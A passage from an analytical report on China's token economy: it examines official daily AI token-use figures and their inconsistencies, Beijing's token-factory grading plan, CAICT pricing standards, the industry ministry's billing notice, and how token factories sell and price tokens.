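| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | 1.4-fold | 12% | 6.2 months |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | 3.6-fold | 53% | 1.6 months |

Liu gave the mid-2025 figure at a press conference in August 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). The latest figure is in TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

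Growth slowed to 12 per cent a month in early 2026 and then sped up to 53 per cent. Popular new products could cause such a jump, but so could a change in which companies report to the NDA.

The figure for the start of 2025 is especially imprecise. The Chinese phrase, 超万亿, only means "more than a trillion", though an English report on the Fujian provincial government's website (2026) gives the figure as "just over 1 trillion". ByteDance announced in December 2024 that its Doubao models alone were processing more than 4 trillion tokens a day. If the true national figure was 5 trillion, use grew sixfold in the first half of 2025, rather than 30-fold.

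There seems to be no official figure for any date after June 2026. State television still used 500 trillion on 17 November, according to Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). National Business Daily's report on Liu's speech three days later has no new figure. A Tencent executive also gave 500 trillion for July in EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026).

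### How the NDA collects its numbers

The NDA surveys China's data resources once a year. Under its survey rules of January 2025, the respondents include government departments, laboratories, banks, centrally owned state companies and larger software companies. Companies in other industries take part if they have revenue of at least 100 million yuan and their own data centre, computing centre or private cloud. The survey covers only mainland China. The previous year's report, *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, used 14,400 valid responses.

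None of the forms in those rules includes a question about tokens. Software companies must report how many general-purpose models they have and how many times a week people use them, which isn't enough to calculate a token count. But the NDA published a token total for 2025 in its report on that year's survey, so it must have added a question or got the number elsewhere.

The survey can't be the source of the March and June 2026 figures either, because respondents report on the previous calendar year by the end of February. The NDA most likely gets these figures directly from the largest AI and cloud companies. It is unclear which companies those are, or whether the list has stayed the same.

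### What counts as a token call

The most important unknown is whether the NDA includes cached input. In the twenty-call agent task described earlier, 182,400 of the 200,000 tokens were cached input. The count falls to 17,600 without cached input, and to 8,000 if only output is counted. The NDA's choice of definition could therefore change the total for this kind of work by up to 25-fold.

The size of the national total suggests that it includes repeated input. IT Home's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026) cites a China Internet Network Information Center report that China had more than 700 million generative AI users in the first half of 2026. If they accounted for all 500 trillion tokens, each would use about 700,000 a day, equal to about 350 of the short chat exchanges in the earlier example. Few people chat that much, so most of the tokens probably come from agents,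 business software and video.

It is also unclear whether the figures include AI companies' internal use. CCTV reported that ByteDance's own staff use large numbers of tokens every day, and an AI company may also run its models for testing or to generate training data. A company could reasonably include all of this use in the figures it reports, or leave it all out.

It is also unclear whether the figures include foreign customers. State television described the 500 trillion as domestic use, but in June Premier Li Qiang referred to the daily token consumption of "Chinese large language models", according to Xinhua's *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"* (2026). The premier's total should include tokens that a customer in Seoul uses through DeepSeek's API, but a domestic total arguably should not. Tokens that a Shanghai company uses on a foreign model are domestic use, although Chinese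 providers would have no record of them.

### Figures that don't fit together

China used about 21,100 trillion tokens in 2025, according to *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (Liu Ying and Liu Boxuan, 2026). That is an average of 58 trillion a day, which is hard to reconcile with the daily series. If daily use had grown at a constant percentage rate within each half of the year, from 1 to 30 trillion in the first and from 30 to 100 trillion in the second, the total would be only about 12,200 trillion. Even if daily use had jumped to 100 trillion on 1 July and stayed there, the total would be about 19,900 trillion. The annual survey may cover more companies than the daily figures do, or the mid-2025 figure may have been far too low.

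iiMedia Research, a Chinese market research firm, estimates the 2025 total at 24,619 trillion tokens, 17 per cent above the NDA's figure.

The survey's data figures don't clarify what the token total measures. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026) reports that China used 101.34 exabytes of data for inference in 2025. Dividing this by the token total gives about 4,800 bytes per token, whereas a typical token of Chinese text takes about five. Images and video take up more space, but the gap is so large that the two statistics probably cover different activities.

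The disagreement over June 2026 is larger. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, put daily use at more than 175 trillion tokens, compared with the NDA's 500 trillion. State television reported CCID's figure on 1 November and the NDA's on 17 November. Both are minimums, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but "more than 175 trillion" would be an unusual way to describe 500 trillion.

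CCID's figure fits the earlier trend better, implying growth of about 8 per cent a month after March, compared with 12 per cent in the first quarter. It also fits the supply of hardware better. China's AI computing capacity was 1,590 exaflops (a measure of calculations per second) at the end of 2025. It had reached 2,185 exaflops by the end of June, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Capacity rose by 37 per cent while the NDA's token count rose fivefold.

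The NDA could still be right, because providers can get more tokens from the same hardware. Yicai reports that Mooncake, a system that runs input and output on separate groups of chips, handles 75 per cent more requests without additional hardware. Cached tokens also need very little computation. TechNode reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model recorded 68 times more token calls in its first week than Hunyuan 2. If the 500 trillion figure is right, much of the increase since March probably came from cached tokens, or from companies that the NDA hadn't counted before.

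Other sources have used older or vaguer figures. On 24 June Li Qiang said only that daily token use had passed 100 trillion by the end of May, a level the NDA had reported for the previous December. A blue book released before the World Internet Conference in November still used the March figure, according to China National Radio's website.

One press account gave 180 trillion for February 2026, which is higher than the official figure for March. Token use may have fallen between the two months, since AI companies ran large promotions around the Spring Festival in February. The account may also have used a different source or a wider definition.

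### The "1,000 trillion words"

Zhang Xianghong, a member of the NDA's expert advisory committee, told CCTV in March that 140 trillion tokens were equivalent to 1,000 trillion Chinese words, or 250 times the holdings of the National Library of China. His conversion works out at about seven words per token.

At CCTV's own rate of 1.5 to 2 characters per token, 140 trillion tokens are 210 to 280 trillion characters. If a Chinese word averages 1.5 to 2 characters, that is 105 to 187 trillion words. Zhang's figure is therefore five to ten times too high, and his 250 libraries should be roughly 26 to 47.

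Zhang may have mixed up words and bytes. At three bytes per character, 280 trillion characters take 840 trillion bytes, which is fairly close to 1,000 trillion. The library comparison is misleading anyway, because token counts include repeated text, such as the same instructions sent by an agent to a model 200 times.

### Does half of China's AI use happen in Beijing?

Zhang Jinrui, an official at Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, told Xinhua that more than half of the 500 trillion daily token calls "were made in Beijing". If this referred to where the users were, the city's roughly 22 million residents would average over 11 million tokens each a day.

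The claim probably doesn't refer to servers either. Beijing's first token factory, a data centre that sells finished tokens, can produce up to 1.4 trillion a day in its first phase, less than 1 per cent of what the claim requires. The city has other data centres, but large AI companies also run their models in provinces with cheaper land and electricity.

Officials most likely assign tokens to the city where the provider has its headquarters. ByteDance, Baidu, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI are all based in Beijing. If so, when a student in Guangzhou asks one of these companies' models a question and a server in Inner Mongolia processes it, the tokens would count towards Beijing's total. Such a figure is useful for showing where the industry is concentrated, but not for planning power supplies or comparing how much residents use AI.

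### ByteDance's share

ByteDance's figures are the best check on the national series because the company has published them regularly. It reported more than 50 trillion tokens a day for Doubao in December 2025, half the NDA's figure for the end of that year. In June 2026, CCTV reported that Doubao had passed 100 trillion a day.

This is over 70 per cent of the NDA's March figure but only 20 per cent of its June figure. Such a large fall in Doubao's share within three months would be surprising, even if its competitors were growing. If Doubao instead kept half of the market, it would have processed about 250 trillion of the national total of 500 trillion tokens a day in June. This is possible because CCTV gave only a minimum figure.

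Other disclosures show how concentrated use is. Xiaomi's MiMo model passed 1 trillion tokens a day by April, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), one of the world's largest banks, told CCTV that it used on the order of 10 billion tokens a day in early 2026. That is about one ten-thousandth of Doubao's daily volume.

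### Comparisons with the United States

American companies publish token counts only occasionally, and each company counts something different. In October 2025 Google said it processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 42 trillion a day. The same month OpenAI reported 6 billion tokens a minute for its API, or 8.6 trillion a day. That figure excluded ChatGPT, its most popular product. The sum of these figures wouldn't be an American total, and both are now more than a year old.

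A better clue is CCTV's description of Doubao as the first model in China, and the third in the world, to pass 100 trillion tokens a day. Two foreign models must therefore have passed that level earlier, and together they were processing more than 200 trillion a day, well above the 140 trillion that the NDA gave for all of China in March.

Chinese media more often rely on rankings from OpenRouter. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang Wei, 2026) reports that Chinese models had higher weekly use there than American ones in the first two weeks of March. In the week to 4 April, Chinese models took the top six places, with 12.27 trillion tokens, according to People's Daily's *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (2026).

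At the NDA's March rate, China was using about 980 trillion tokens a week, so the OpenRouter figure equals little more than 1 per cent of that.

American models also seem to have led for at least one week after the Chinese run in March. Xinhua's Korean service reported that by 26 July Chinese models had been ahead for 13 consecutive weeks, so that streak began only in late April. The rankings show how quickly developers switch models, but they cover too little of either country's use to show which one uses more AI. CCTV nevertheless cited them just before calling China one of the world's most active users.

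### Token use as a gauge of activity

Electricity use is a good precedent for treating token use as a gauge of activity. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged Liaoning province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he didn't trust the official output figures. A sudden fall in electricity use is a good sign that factories are idle, whatever their products are worth.

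Token use can work the same way within one company. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) reports that the Guizhou data company run by Tang Hanlin used just under 3 billion tokens a day in January and nearly 12 billion in April. Its orders rose from under 70,000 to over 280,000. Both grew about fourfold, so token use was a good guide to the company's business, as one would expect when a company sells much the same service throughout.

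The comparison is weaker for the whole country because tokens differ between models and the mix of uses keeps changing. CCTV reported in September that China's internet data services had used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours so far in 2026, over 40 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. Token use rose nearly 17-fold in the year to June, according to the NDA. Data centres do much besides AI, so their electricity use needn't rise in step with token use, but the difference in growth shows how little electricity an additional token can take.

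### Does it measure economic value?

Liu called token use a key indicator of the AI industry's ability to create value, according to CnTechPost. In March he also said rising token use showed that the sector had become much more competitive, as Yicai Global's *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (2026) reports.

The total is a poor measure even of sales. At DeepSeek's September prices, the chat exchange in the earlier example averaged 2.50 yuan per million tokens, while the twenty-call agent task averaged 0.225 yuan. At those rates, 500 trillion daily tokens would bring in 1.25 billion yuan a day if they all came from such chats, but only about 113 million if they all came from such agent tasks. A shift from chatbots to agents could therefore raise the national token count while sales fell.

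Falling prices have a similar effect. Ouyang and Huang describe a loop in which cheaper tokens increase demand, and the larger volume spreads providers' fixed costs, making tokens cheaper still. Customers start using AI for tasks that weren't worth the old price. These tasks usually produce less value per token than the ones customers were already paying for.

A month before Liu's speech, Julian Sun, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, criticised the measure in *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标* (Sun, 2026). He argued that AI companies increasingly use token consumption to advertise their scale and market leadership, although it is a poor guide to business value, efficiency or sustainability. Sales figures would be a better measure of the industry's size, and results would be a better measure of the benefit to users. ICBC, for example, claims that its AI assistant cut an hour of a client manager's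 work to two or three minutes.

### Tokenmaxxing

"Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using tokens mainly to raise a usage count. An employee whose manager ranks staff by AI use might leave agents running overnight on pointless tasks, or send a whole archive with every question. CCTV called token consumption a key indicator of how productively people and companies use AI, but setting targets for it gives them a reason to inflate it.

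Inflating a token count would also be cheap, much cheaper than faking a factory's electricity use. At the agent's average price of 0.225 yuan per million tokens, ICBC could roughly double its count by adding 10 billion tokens a day for about 2,250 yuan. Adding a trillion tokens a day to the national total would cost 225,000 yuan, or as little as 20,000 if nearly all of them were cached input.

There is no good estimate of how much of China's total comes from tokenmaxxing. Tokenmaxxing is unlikely to explain growth from 100 billion to hundreds of trillions, since most customers pay for their tokens and have budgets. It is more likely to distort smaller totals, such as those of a department, a company or a city competing to show progress.

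### Forecasts

JPMorgan predicts that China's use of tokens for inference will grow about 370-fold between 2025 and 2030, according to Xinhua. That growth would raise the NDA's total for 2025 to about 21,000 trillion tokens a day in 2030. iiMedia forecasts growth of 210 per cent a year, which would give a similar figure, about 19,000 trillion.

These forecasts imply that growth will slow sharply. Use would need to grow only about 2.5-fold a year from 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026 to reach either figure.

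iiMedia's forecast for 2026 may already be too low. It expects 111,800 trillion tokens for the year, or about 306 trillion a day. If the NDA's figures are right and use stayed at 500 trillion after June, the total would be about 128,000 trillion. With CCID's figure and no further growth, it would be only about 57,000 trillion. A forecaster who doesn't know which June figure to believe can't tell whether this year's prediction was too cautious or far too bold.

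The research firm IDC expects more than 350 million active agents in China and expects token use to grow more than 30-fold a year on average, according to CnTechPost. That rate can't last long, because five years of it would multiply token use by more than 24 million.

These forecasts don't predict spending. Fang Lei, chairman of the Chinese AI infrastructure company DataCanvas, told Xinhua that if recent trends continue, the cost of a token could fall to a thousandth of its current level within three years. If prices fell by as much and JPMorgan's volume forecast were right, China would use hundreds of times as many tokens in 2030 as in 2025 but could spend less on them in total.

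## What rules and standards have followed the name?

By early December 2026, China's industry ministry had ordered cloud and data-centre companies to bill tokens accurately, but no authority had set how much text or work a token represents. That order is the only firm requirement about tokens in the main policy texts that followed the March announcements. In the others, officials explore ideas, encourage companies or promise standards they have not yet written.

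### How firmly each text is worded

Chinese officials use "explore" (探索) for something that companies and local governments may try, with no promise that it will become policy. "Encourage" (鼓励) and "support" (支持) signal approval and sometimes funding. "Ensure" (确保) creates a duty, which matters most when the same document gives someone the power to inspect and punish.

| Text | Operative words on tokens | Force |
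|---|---|---|
| NDA dataset plan, published 8 June | "explore" (探索) token trading | Explores |
| Liu Liehong at the Guiyang data expo, late August | "research and explore" (研究探索) subscriptions and payment by results | Explores |
| Beijing action plan, 18 September | "draw up" (制定) grades for token factories; "support" (支持) companies that test quality | Commits the city to a standard; encourages companies |
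| Liu in Changsha, 20 November | "improve" (健全) standards for metering, billing and quality testing | Promises |
| Industry ministry's billing notice, published 4 December | "ensure" (确保) accurate billing of token counts; "explore" (探索) a unified billing unit | Commands accurate billing; explores the unit |

### The NDA's plans and speeches

The dataset plan is mostly about collecting and labelling data for training AI. The NDA released a draft on 15 April and gave the public a week to comment. It issued the final version on 3 June, according to Jamestown, an American research foundation, and published it five days later.

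Tokens come up late in the draft of the National Data Administration's (NDA) *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), which Georgetown University researchers published in English. The eighteenth measure lists ways to earn money from data, from selling basic data packages to API calls and complete services. The NDA then proposes to explore token trading and to "build" a system that uses tokens to price datasets. The system is still an aspiration despite the word "build", because the chapter opens with a plan to "explore a value system based on tokens". The sentence barely changed in the final version, which Shijie Wang quotes in his Jamestown article on the token economy.

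The same NDA draft proposed no standard for tokens, but it was firmer on other subjects. It would "strictly prohibit" the illegal collection or use of sensitive data and "accelerate" national standards for the format, labelling and quality of datasets.

Tokens were also missing from the People's Daily's 20 May summary of the NDA's 2026 work plan for the digital economy. Two days later Liu spoke at a symposium on bringing the token economy into the agency's work, as Zhu reports in *China to Advance High-Quality Development of Token Economy, NDA Director Says*. The symposium put the subject on the NDA's agenda but didn't create any rules.

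Liu's August proposals sounded firmer in English than in Chinese. Yicai reported that the NDA would "research and explore" business models such as payment by results. The headline of China Daily's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026) suggests that trials of token subscriptions had begun, but the pilots Liu announced were for data labelling, in 32 cities. China Daily describes the subscriptions as tied to the value that tokens generate, but the Chinese phrase, 词元增值订阅, could equally mean a token subscription with extra services, since 增值 is the usual word for "value-added" services in telecoms.

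In November Liu told a computing conference in Changsha that the NDA would improve standards for metering, billing and quality testing, and would "resolutely avoid" low-quality duplicate construction, according to Yicai. In its April draft, the NDA had similarly warned regions not to follow the latest trend blindly in data labelling.

Local governments had already given Liu reason to worry. In June the Chongqing government called for high-performance, low-cost "token factories" in its plan for an energy and computing hub, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). Inner Mongolia has a large token factory, and Xing reports that Guizhou offers companies up to 500,000 yuan towards the tokens they buy. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission announced "Token vouchers" in its 2026 subsidy notice. These help pay for calls to another company's model if the buyer and the cloud seller aren't affiliated.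 The condition makes it harder to collect a subsidy by trading with a sister company, but a buyer can still waste subsidised tokens.

A warning in a speech does little to limit this kind of spending. Yicai's account mentions no test for telling a useful factory from a duplicate, and no penalty for building a duplicate.

### Beijing's action plan

Beijing's plan for 2026–2028 is the most detailed local policy. The city's economy and information technology bureau published it jointly with the development and reform commission. Xinhua counts ten measures, including token factories, quality testing, platforms for distributing tokens, and services for customers abroad. China News Service (2026), in *北京制定专项行动方案发展词元经济*, reports that banks are to develop loans for computing infrastructure and token use, and that software engineers can retrain as "token engineers", learning to tune models and speed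 up inference.

Zhang Jinrui, who heads the bureau's digital industry division, called the plan the first provincial-level policy dedicated to the token economy, according to China Daily. Whether that is true depends on what counts as dedicated, because eleven days before the plan came out, Xing had listed Guangdong, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Anhui among the places with special token policies.

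The city will grade token factories on at least five measures. When it published the plan, it had not yet set the thresholds and weights, which will determine what earns a high grade.

**Models supported.** Supporting many models gives customers more choice and takes some work, because engineers have to adapt each model to a factory's chips. However, counting models favours companies that resell many over those that make a few good ones. China Mobile's platform offers more than 300 models, according to Xinhua, while DeepSeek mainly sells its own. An operator could also raise its count by adding models that nobody uses.

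**Throughput** is the number of tokens processed per second. Operators raise it by batching, or running many customers' requests through the chips together. Suppose a server can generate 100 tokens per second for one customer, or 40 tokens per second each for 50 customers. Batching raises its total output from 100 to 2,000 tokens per second, but each customer waits two and a half times as long for the same answer. The city's term, 词元吞吐速度 ("token throughput speed"), could refer to either the total or the speed per customer.

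**Time to first token** is the delay between sending a request and receiving the start of the answer. It includes any time in a queue and the time the model takes to process the input, so it grows with longer documents. Reasoning models make it harder to define. In the earlier chat example, the model generated 600 reasoning tokens and then a 400-token answer. If it starts after half a second and generates 50 tokens per second, the first reasoning token arrives at 0.5 seconds, but the answer doesn't begin until 12.5 seconds. The Chinese term, 首字延迟, literally means "first-character delay", which suggests the later time, though operators would prefer the earlier one.

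The **cache hit rate** is the share of input that the provider can take from its cache instead of computing it again. A high rate saves electricity and lowers bills, but it depends on the customers as well as the operator. In the earlier examples, the rate was zero for the single chat exchange, 80 per cent for the five-call agent task and 95 per cent for the twenty-call task. A factory that mainly serves agents would therefore score higher than an equally well-run one that serves short, unrelated questions. Xing reports that An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said at the August expo that agents' automatic calls first used more tokens than people's calls in February, and used five times as many by August.

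**Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. If the servers use 10 million kilowatt-hours a year and cooling, lighting and other equipment use 2 million, the PUE is 1.2. A lower PUE is better, and 1.0 would mean no overhead.

PUE can get worse when a factory becomes more efficient. If new chips do the same work with 5 million kilowatt-hours and the overhead falls to 1.5 million, total use drops from 12 million to 6.5 million, but the PUE rises to 1.3. Tokens per kilowatt-hour from a named model would be a more useful figure for a token factory, since it would reflect the efficiency of the chips and software as well as the cooling.

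The grades could be worth a lot of money, because the plan pairs them with better access to land, energy quotas and network connections, and with support for industry-leading factories. An operator would have good reason to optimise for the five measures, regardless of what its customers need.

### Idle tokens and uneven quality

Chen Guangming, a deputy head of division at the Beijing bureau, wants the grading system to discourage what he calls idling (空转). The term suggests tokens that do no useful work, such as those an agent uses while repeating the same steps. Beijing Daily (2026) reports in *世界级词元工厂将加快形成 北京首发词元经济专项行动方案* that he thinks idling persists and that standards for factories haven't been unified.

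The five measures are badly suited to that purpose. An agent stuck in a loop repeatedly sends nearly the same text, which raises both throughput and the cache hit rate, so a factory running mostly such agents could earn an excellent grade.

Chen also complained about quality, saying that users get vastly different results from the same model depending on the channel they use. A seller may have compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, or quietly substituted a smaller one. The plan supports software companies in working with outside evaluators to "explore" a testing platform, which is a better answer to this problem than grading data centres.

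The platform's proposed funding creates a conflict of interest, though. The platform would support itself by selling services such as consulting and model routing, which means choosing a model for each customer request. A company that earns money by sending customers to certain sellers shouldn't also rank those sellers unless someone independent can check the tests.

Chen told Beijing Daily that the government wouldn't set token prices and would continue to leave them mainly to the market.

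### CAICT's work on token services

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has gone further on pricing, launching an assessment of token services under its "Trusted Cloud" label by early June. Chen Ruihao, a senior manager in its cloud computing department, described the assessment in Xinhua's *梳理运营商的新增“计费单元”——词元* (2026).

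Chen Ruihao wants to judge answers by whether they are correct, relevant, complete, fluent and safe, and to give services a quality label that ordinary users can understand. This addresses a complaint Xinhua put to him, that a customer may buy 10 million tokens and get bad answers or code that doesn't run. Of all the official proposals, this one comes closest to measuring what customers pay for. It would also take a lot of work to do well, because correctness depends on the task and the label would need updating for every new version of a model.

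His plan for a pricing standard has three parts: a system of token grades, a framework that makes the costs behind prices transparent, and pricing guidance that the industry agrees on. CAICT would start with common principles and disclosure rules, then develop detailed pricing models for each grade, and finally set "binding" pricing norms.

That last step is hard to reconcile with the promise from Beijing's officials to leave prices to the market. CAICT could mean binding rules on how sellers present their prices, which would be compatible with that promise, but rules on how much more a better grade may cost would break it.

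Other bodies are working on related standards. MLex's *China plans computing-service pricing, assessment standards as AI capacity surges* (2026) reports that in July the industry ministry announced plans for standards on assessing computing services and on the market-based pricing of computing power. Guangdong "encourages" telecom operators to improve token pricing standards, according to the headline of a Securities Times report. Operators know their billing systems well, but they also sell tokens, so a standard they write themselves may suit sellers better than buyers.

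Defining the token, as the April draft vocabulary does, doesn't determine whether a customer pays for a request that fails halfway, for instructions the provider adds to every message, or for a retry the customer didn't ask for. A billing standard would have to settle these questions, but CAICT doesn't appear to have published a draft on them by early December.

### The industry ministry's billing notice

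The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology signed its notice on 24 September and published it on 4 December. The notice, *关于规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作的通知* (2026), covers billing for cloud servers, storage and computing as well as AI models. It goes to provincial telecom regulators, the three state telecom operators, CAICT, and companies in the data-centre business.

Provincial regulators must make sure that companies bill accurately for a list of items, including the number of tokens in calls to large models. Companies must display their prices fully and clearly, and their billing systems must match those prices. Bills must show the type of service, usage details and a breakdown of the charge. Customers must also receive the necessary reminders and usage warnings.

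The ministry singles out agents and long conversations as likely sources of disputes. In the twenty-call agent task, the cache discount reduced the off-peak cost from 0.224 to 0.045 yuan, but a customer whose bill listed only "200,000 tokens" couldn't tell whether the provider had applied it. If the bill listed cached input, uncached input and output separately, the customer could see that a discount was missing. The notice doesn't mention caching, so whether providers must list it depends on how regulators interpret the "make-up" of a charge. Usage warnings could help the owner of a "lobster" left running overnight.

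Regulators can monitor billing platforms, run spot checks and require reports. If a company evades supervision or harms customers through inaccurate billing, they can summon its managers, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If its conduct meets the legal definition of dishonesty, they can put it on a telecom blacklist. The notice does not specify any fines, but blacklisting could be serious for a company that needs a telecom licence.

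The notice is about data-centre services and the companies that provide them, so it clearly covers a cloud company that hosts models. It is less clear whether it covers a model developer that runs on rented servers and sells only through its own API.

"Accurate" is also open to interpretation as long as each provider has its own tokenizer. At a minimum, the bill should match the provider's price list and the number of tokens the model processed. Inspectors can check more of this than customers can, since they may be able to see server records and hidden reasoning. But the seller supplies those records, which is the weakness Hoque and colleagues identified in audits of token counts. Spot checks using the regulators' own test requests would provide stronger evidence, at least for input and visible answers.

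In August the ministry began testing some of this in token-billing pilots in Beijing, Zhejiang, Anhui and Guizhou, according to its explanation of the notice. Participants are to standardise what sellers include in a bill, verify token usage and look for billing risks. The results would be the best guide to how often token bills are wrong, but the ministry gave none when it announced the pilots.

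The ministry asks companies only to "explore" a "scientific and unified" standard billing unit for the data-centre business. This unit need not be the token, since the same notice also lists server hours, storage capacity and chip-hours alongside tokens as things to bill for, and no single unit easily fits them all. The ministry may want one standard unit for each service, or a common measure of computing from which companies could calculate the others.

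The notice doesn't use the official name either. It has "Token" in Latin letters, without 词元 beside it, although the ministry signed it about six months after the terminology committee recommended the Chinese term. Xinhua and Han Zhongnan (2026), writing in the Securities Times, both added 词元 themselves.

### Is Beijing regulating too early?

Shijie Wang argued in June that the government was defining and regulating tokens before the private market had matured. In his view, early rules mostly determined who could take part in the token trade, and oversight of prices might come next. He expected state-approved standards and evaluations to become the de facto benchmarks for government procurement, state companies' cloud purchases and industry certification. He also pointed to China Telecom, a state-owned operator that had formed an industry alliance with itself at the centre of the ecosystem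 and its standards.

The timing argument is weaker for API access, which companies had sold by the token for years before March 2026. It is stronger for trading tokens between companies or using them to value datasets. These uses are much newer, and officials started writing policy before much of a market for them existed.

Wang's prediction about procurement is plausible because state buyers need a defensible way to choose between suppliers. Suppose a city hospital has three bids with different models and token prices. An official who picks the bidder with a CAICT certificate can justify the choice in an audit, even if another model would have worked better. Once enough buyers do this, a voluntary certificate becomes a condition of doing business with the state. The dataset plan could help this along, although the relevant passage in its April draft covers only data, which it called on government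 departments and state companies to lead in buying and to budget for. There is little evidence so far of tenders that require a particular token standard.

His prediction about prices has only partly come true, because the ministry now supervises whether bills are accurate but not whether prices are reasonable.

Officials justify the rules mainly as consumer protection. In its explanation, the ministry cites increasingly complex billing and customers' rights to information, choice and fair dealing. It also says that reliable billing helps honest companies compete. This is a good argument, because a provider could easily make up for a low listed price by overreporting tokens. Waiting for the market to mature wouldn't fix that, since customers can't see most of what they would need to check.

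### What a fixed unit could get wrong

Caution is much more justified in defining a common unit. Hu Jianbo of the National Data Development Research Institute told CCTV that the same number of tokens can have completely different value depending on the model, the data and the difficulty of the task. He also called for better industry standards, which is consistent with his point as long as a standard doesn't treat all tokens as equally valuable.

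New technology could also quickly make a fixed unit obsolete. The manager of a Guiyang studio that makes AI dramas told CCTV that one second of 1080p video takes roughly 50,000 tokens. If a developer found a way to encode the same second in 25,000, viewers would see no difference, but any official conversion rate would be wrong by a factor of two. Researchers have also built language models that read raw bytes without a tokenizer. Developers of such models would have to invent a token count to comply with a rule based on today's models.

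A poorly chosen unit might even slow such improvements. If subsidies, grades or procurement rules reward token sales, a company that learns to do the same job with half as many tokens looks half as productive. Payment by results, which Liu proposed exploring in August, would avoid this problem.

Xinhua compares tokens with mobile data, which operators sold by the kilobyte in the 2G era and which later became cheap enough for nearly everyone. The kilobyte stayed in use through several generations of technology because it is the same size on every network. Regulators could check an operator's meter without knowing what the data contained.

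The ministry's approach avoids most of these risks for now. A duty to bill accurately applies to whatever unit a company uses in its price list, so it would still make sense if the industry switched to charging by the character or the finished task. Binding price grades or official conversion rates would be much harder to undo, because contracts, subsidies and certificates would by then depend on them.

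## How are tokens made, sold and traded in China?

Chinese companies mostly sell tokens as a metered service. A data centre runs a model and charges by the token, or a telecom operator sells a monthly allowance of tokens. The first deal on Inner Mongolia's token exchange was also a sale of this kind. "Token loans" are loans of ordinary money. Resellers also offer cheap access to well-known models, but two audits found that many of the resellers they tested delivered something that didn't behave like the advertised model.

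### From electricity to tokens

A traditional computing centre rents out chips. The customer has to install a model, keep it running and pay for the chips even when nobody is using them. A token factory, which Xinhua compares to a power plant, runs the model itself, and its customers pay only for the tokens they use.

When a request arrives through the API, the factory checks the customer's key and balance, then passes it to a server that already has the chosen model loaded. The chips process the input and generate the answer, while a billing system counts the tokens and deducts the charge. Liu Hua, a company executive quoted in Tongji University's *Wang Hongwei*, demonstrated such a system by giving an agent two commands. Within about a minute, the screen showed how many tokens the commands had used.

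Suppose a server costs 100 yuan an hour to rent and can generate 50 million tokens an hour at full load. A customer who uses all of that capacity pays 2 yuan per million tokens, while one who needs only 5 million tokens an hour pays 20 yuan per million. If a token factory charges 4 yuan per million, renting is cheaper only for customers who use more than half of the server's capacity. The factory can charge small customers less than they would pay to rent because it runs many customers' requests on the same machine, but it takes on the risk that the machine will stand idle.

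### Beijing's first factory

The software company iSoftStone opened Beijing No. 1 Token Factory on 10 June in Yizhuang, an industrial zone in south-east Beijing. According to Beijing Daily's *北京首座词元工厂日产1.4万亿词元* (2026), its first phase can produce 1.4 trillion tokens a day, or about 16 million a second.

That is 0.28 per cent of the 500 trillion daily tokens that the NDA reported for June, or 0.8 per cent of CCID's lower figure of 175 trillion. The factory's long-term goal is 10 trillion a day, which would involve sites near wind and solar power in Zhangjiakou and Ulanqab. That output would be 2 per cent of the NDA's figure.

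The 1.4 trillion figure is a capacity, although the newspaper's headline presents it as actual output. It is also hard to interpret without knowing which models the factory runs and how much of the total is cached input. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices from September, a full day's capacity would bring in 3.5 million yuan if customers used it for short chats like the earlier example, but only 315,000 yuan for twenty-call agent tasks.

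The promised speed is unclear too. Beijing Daily's website reported at the opening that half of all tasks would get a response within six seconds and 90% within ten. The newspaper later reported that the factory *completes* half of its tasks within six seconds. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write only 300 tokens in that time, which is enough for a short answer but not for much reasoning.

As an example of what the capacity is for, Liu Yi, a senior vice-president of iSoftStone, said that a researcher who wanted a review of tens of millions of papers would need 100 million tokens. But that allows at most ten tokens per paper, barely enough for a title. Processing the full text of the papers would take thousands of times as many.

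By August Yizhuang had a second factory and was subsidising companies' use of tokens. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported in *北京经开区推出专项政策支持词元全产业链发展* that the zone would refund half of a company's token costs, up to 5 million yuan. To get the full amount, a company would have to spend 10 million yuan, which would buy 4 trillion tokens at the chat example's average price, or about three days of the first factory's capacity. The zone also offers up to 50 million yuan to operators of a "super entrance", a platform that would send each request to a suitable model and data centre and settle all the bills in one place.

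### The price rises of spring 2026

Businesses can buy tokens directly from a model's developer or from a cloud provider that hosts several models. From March 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu announced higher prices for AI computing and related services on their clouds. Huanqiu reported increases of up to 400 per cent for some core products.

The immediate cause was a shortage of chips just as agents became popular. In the week of 9 to 15 March, OpenClaw alone accounted for 20 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Rents for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had already risen 15 to 30 per cent by the end of February.

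But higher chip rents can't explain a price five times as high, even if chips were a provider's only cost. Providers probably either had been selling some products very cheaply to attract customers or used the shortage to increase their margins. Analysts at Kaiyuan Securities called it a seller's market and expected further price increases.

### Tokens on the phone bill

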